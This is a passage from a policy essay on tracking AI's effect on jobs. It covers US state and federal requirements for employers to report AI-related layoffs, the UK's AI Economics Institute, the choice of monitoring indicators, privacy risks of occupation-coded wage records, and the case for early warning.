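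Companies might also choose what to share. *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI’s Impact on Jobs* (Goodger and Wierzbicka, 2026) argues that AI providers benefit when people believe AI at work is inevitable, and calls for a legal duty to give researchers access. Rogers considers voluntary sharing a reasonable start, but warns that participating firms may be unusual and may describe their AI use selectively. Rogers therefore wants officials to check the results against administrative records. Even honest, complete usage data measure AI adoption, not job displacement.

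### Asking employers whether AI was the reason

Lawmakers have mostly chosen the simpler approach of requiring employers to report layoffs caused by AI. In the United States, the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act and similar state laws already require large employers to give notice of mass layoffs, usually 60 days ahead. These notices are among the few official records that arrive before people lose their jobs.

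In 2025 New York began asking employers on their layoff notices whether the layoffs were related to AI. In the year since the change no employer has said yes, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). Yet over the first 11 months of 2026, employers across the country publicly attributed 142,393 planned job cuts to AI, or 21 percent of all the cuts counted by Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs.

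The two figures cover different places and types of layoff, but employers' incentives probably also contribute to the gap. A company may look efficient if it tells investors it is replacing staff with AI, though telling a state agency the same thing invites questions. Neither figure is a good count of displacement. The Challenger total is about 13,000 cuts a month, less than 1 percent of the layoffs employers report in JOLTS.

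The table gives the main state laws and bills as they stood in late 2026.

| State | What employers must report | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Whether a mass layoff is related to AI | In force since 2025 |
| Connecticut | Whether a mass layoff is related to AI or other technological change | In force since October 2026 |
| California | Mass layoffs, relocations and terminations caused by AI or other automation | Signed September 30, 2026; takes effect July 2027 |
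| New York (AI Labor Information Act) | Yearly totals of jobs and hours that AI has removed or added, including positions left unfilled | Passed by the legislature; awaiting the governor's decision in September 2026 |
| New Jersey (S4458) | Job cuts caused by AI, with rewards for retraining | Introduced by September 2026 |

The California law, SB 951, leaves the coverage thresholds, the 60-day notice and the penalties unchanged, according to the law firm Littler's summary, *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. It also requires the state to publish a summary of technological displacement every quarter. An earlier version would have made employers tell the state when they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI, according to a California State Assembly analysis. That would have captured lost hiring, which layoff notices omit. Under the law that passed, the state will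 instead study AI's effect on hiring, according to Giella. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 951 (Reyes)* (2026) estimated that another early version would cost the state $1.8 million to set up and at least $400,000 a year.

New York's AI Labor Information Act comes closest to covering missing hires. It would apply to publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). Sponsors were still pressing Governor Kathy Hochul to act on September 4. A yearly report would be too slow for early warning, but it could help investigators explain a warning they already have.

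In Congress, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would require large firms and federal agencies to report layoffs linked to AI to the Labor Department. Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley announced it in November 2025, and House members introduced a version in June 2026. The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, the subject of the July hearing, would require employers to disclose when AI was a "substantial factor" in a mass layoff. Both remain proposals. GovAI, a research center, reviewed six such bills in *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* and doubts that anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI.

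Rogers points out that the PREPARE Act would accept a good-faith statement about the cause of layoffs, with no standard way of measuring it. A firm that lays off 200 people after a merger, a fall in sales and a software purchase could honestly report that AI was a cause or that it wasn't. Rogers recommends that employers identify the affected occupations and tasks using the government's standard lists, so that officials can check the answers against other records.

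A government should use employers' reports that AI caused job cuts as evidence in an inquiry, but never to trigger the alarm. If a report brought penalties, firms would blame something else, and if it brought retraining money, as New Jersey's bill proposes, some would blame AI for ordinary cuts. Firms would have less reason to manipulate occupation codes, as long as an alarm had no consequences for them. If it did, an employer might relabel its remaining clerks as "AI coordinators".

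### Who would run it

Britain has gone furthest in assigning this monitoring to a permanent body. The Treasury and the technology department launched the AI Economics Institute (2026) in June, with the economist Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate, as chair. According to its prospectus, the institute plans to build dashboards on AI adoption and its economic effects for the whole government, link public and private data, and try to get usage data from AI companies. It has already begun asking businesses for aggregated figures on how AI is changing their workforces, according to the law firm CMS (2026).

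The institute doesn't set policy, which makes sense for a monitor, because a ministry might doubt a warning if it would have to pay for retraining, or believe one if it wanted a bigger budget. But the institute doesn't commit to a particular measure of job transitions, and British payroll records don't list occupations either.

The European Commission has promised a high-level expert group that will, among other things, identify tools for monitoring AI's effects on work and giving early warning of them. As of mid-October 2026, it had not yet fulfilled this promise. Goodger and Wierzbicka would go further by creating a permanent unit in the Commission's employment department that publishes live dashboards.

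At a workshop in Brussels in June 2026, economists, civil servants and campaigners ranked the indicators that a monitoring body should follow. The top four were vacancies for junior jobs, AI exposure and adoption by occupation, changes in firm structure caused by AI, and the share of national income that goes to workers.

The four indicators did not include job-to-job moves or any other count of people changing jobs. Leaving out total job-to-job moves is defensible, since displacement can push the total up or down. But vacancies alone are a weak substitute for hires, because employers post several advertisements per hire and that number changes over time. None of the four indicators would show where displaced workers end up. The share of income going to workers is also a poor early signal, because it reflects the combined effects of past changes in jobs and pay.

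The PREPARE Act would set up an AI Workforce Research Hub in the US Labor Department to monitor, among other things, how people move between jobs affected by AI. This is the closest American proposal to a job transition monitor. Rogers supports the hub if it connects the records that states already hold, but expects the bill's funding to be too small for the Bureau of Labor Statistics to speed up its forecasts much.

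Any such body would also have to keep its list of occupations current. If a displaced clerk takes a job too new to have its own code, the clerk will appear in a catch-all category of the transition matrix, and officials won't be able to tell whether the move was a good one. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* offers workforce leaders five strategies for handling data that miss jobs created by new technologies.

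### Privacy

The monitor would hold each worker's Social Security number, employer, pay, occupation and perhaps work location in one place. Published tables could identify people even without names. If a county has one actuary, a table showing that an actuary there left work reveals who it was. Statistical agencies normally withhold such small counts, but that also hides small occupations. An average occupation in Alaska has fewer than 1,000 workers, perhaps 80 of them under 26, and only a handful of those change jobs in a quarter.

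Supporters of adding occupation to wage records also want it for other purposes. Connecticut officials told Evermore and Raderman that it would help them catch fraudulent benefit claims, for example by asking claimants for their old job title. The America First Policy Institute wants to use it to police means-tested programs. These may be good uses, but a worker whose employer entered the wrong code could have trouble getting benefits. A law that adds occupation to the records should specify who may use it and let workers correct mistakes.

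Strict rules also slow down research. Rogers describes long approval times for access to federal data and inconsistent privacy reviews across agencies. If a monitoring system needed new approval every quarter, its warnings would lose much of their lead time, so it would need permanent access under rules settled in advance.

### Whether governments need early warning at all

Unemployment insurance pays people who lose their jobs, whatever the reason, so officials don't have to predict which occupation will be next. If support were generous and available to everyone who needed it, a government could do without much of this monitoring system. GovAI's list of what a fuller response would need includes strengthening unemployment insurance and designing policies that can expand as AI's effects grow. A government that can't fund both monitoring and better support should probably improve support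 first, because that helps workers even if AI displaces few of them.

Early warning matters for decisions whose results take years to appear. A student who starts a two-year bookkeeping course in September 2027 will look for work in the summer of 2029. If hiring of bookkeepers is already falling, the student needs to know before enrolling, and unemployment insurance won't help someone who has never had a job. Colleges also need time to close one course and open another.

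False alarms do the most harm when students are choosing an occupation. If officials published every alarm based on a single quarter of data, 72 healthy occupations a year would appear on the list, and some students would avoid occupations that would have needed workers. The public list should therefore contain only alarms that have passed both the confirmation and the inquiry, even though this would delay it by months.
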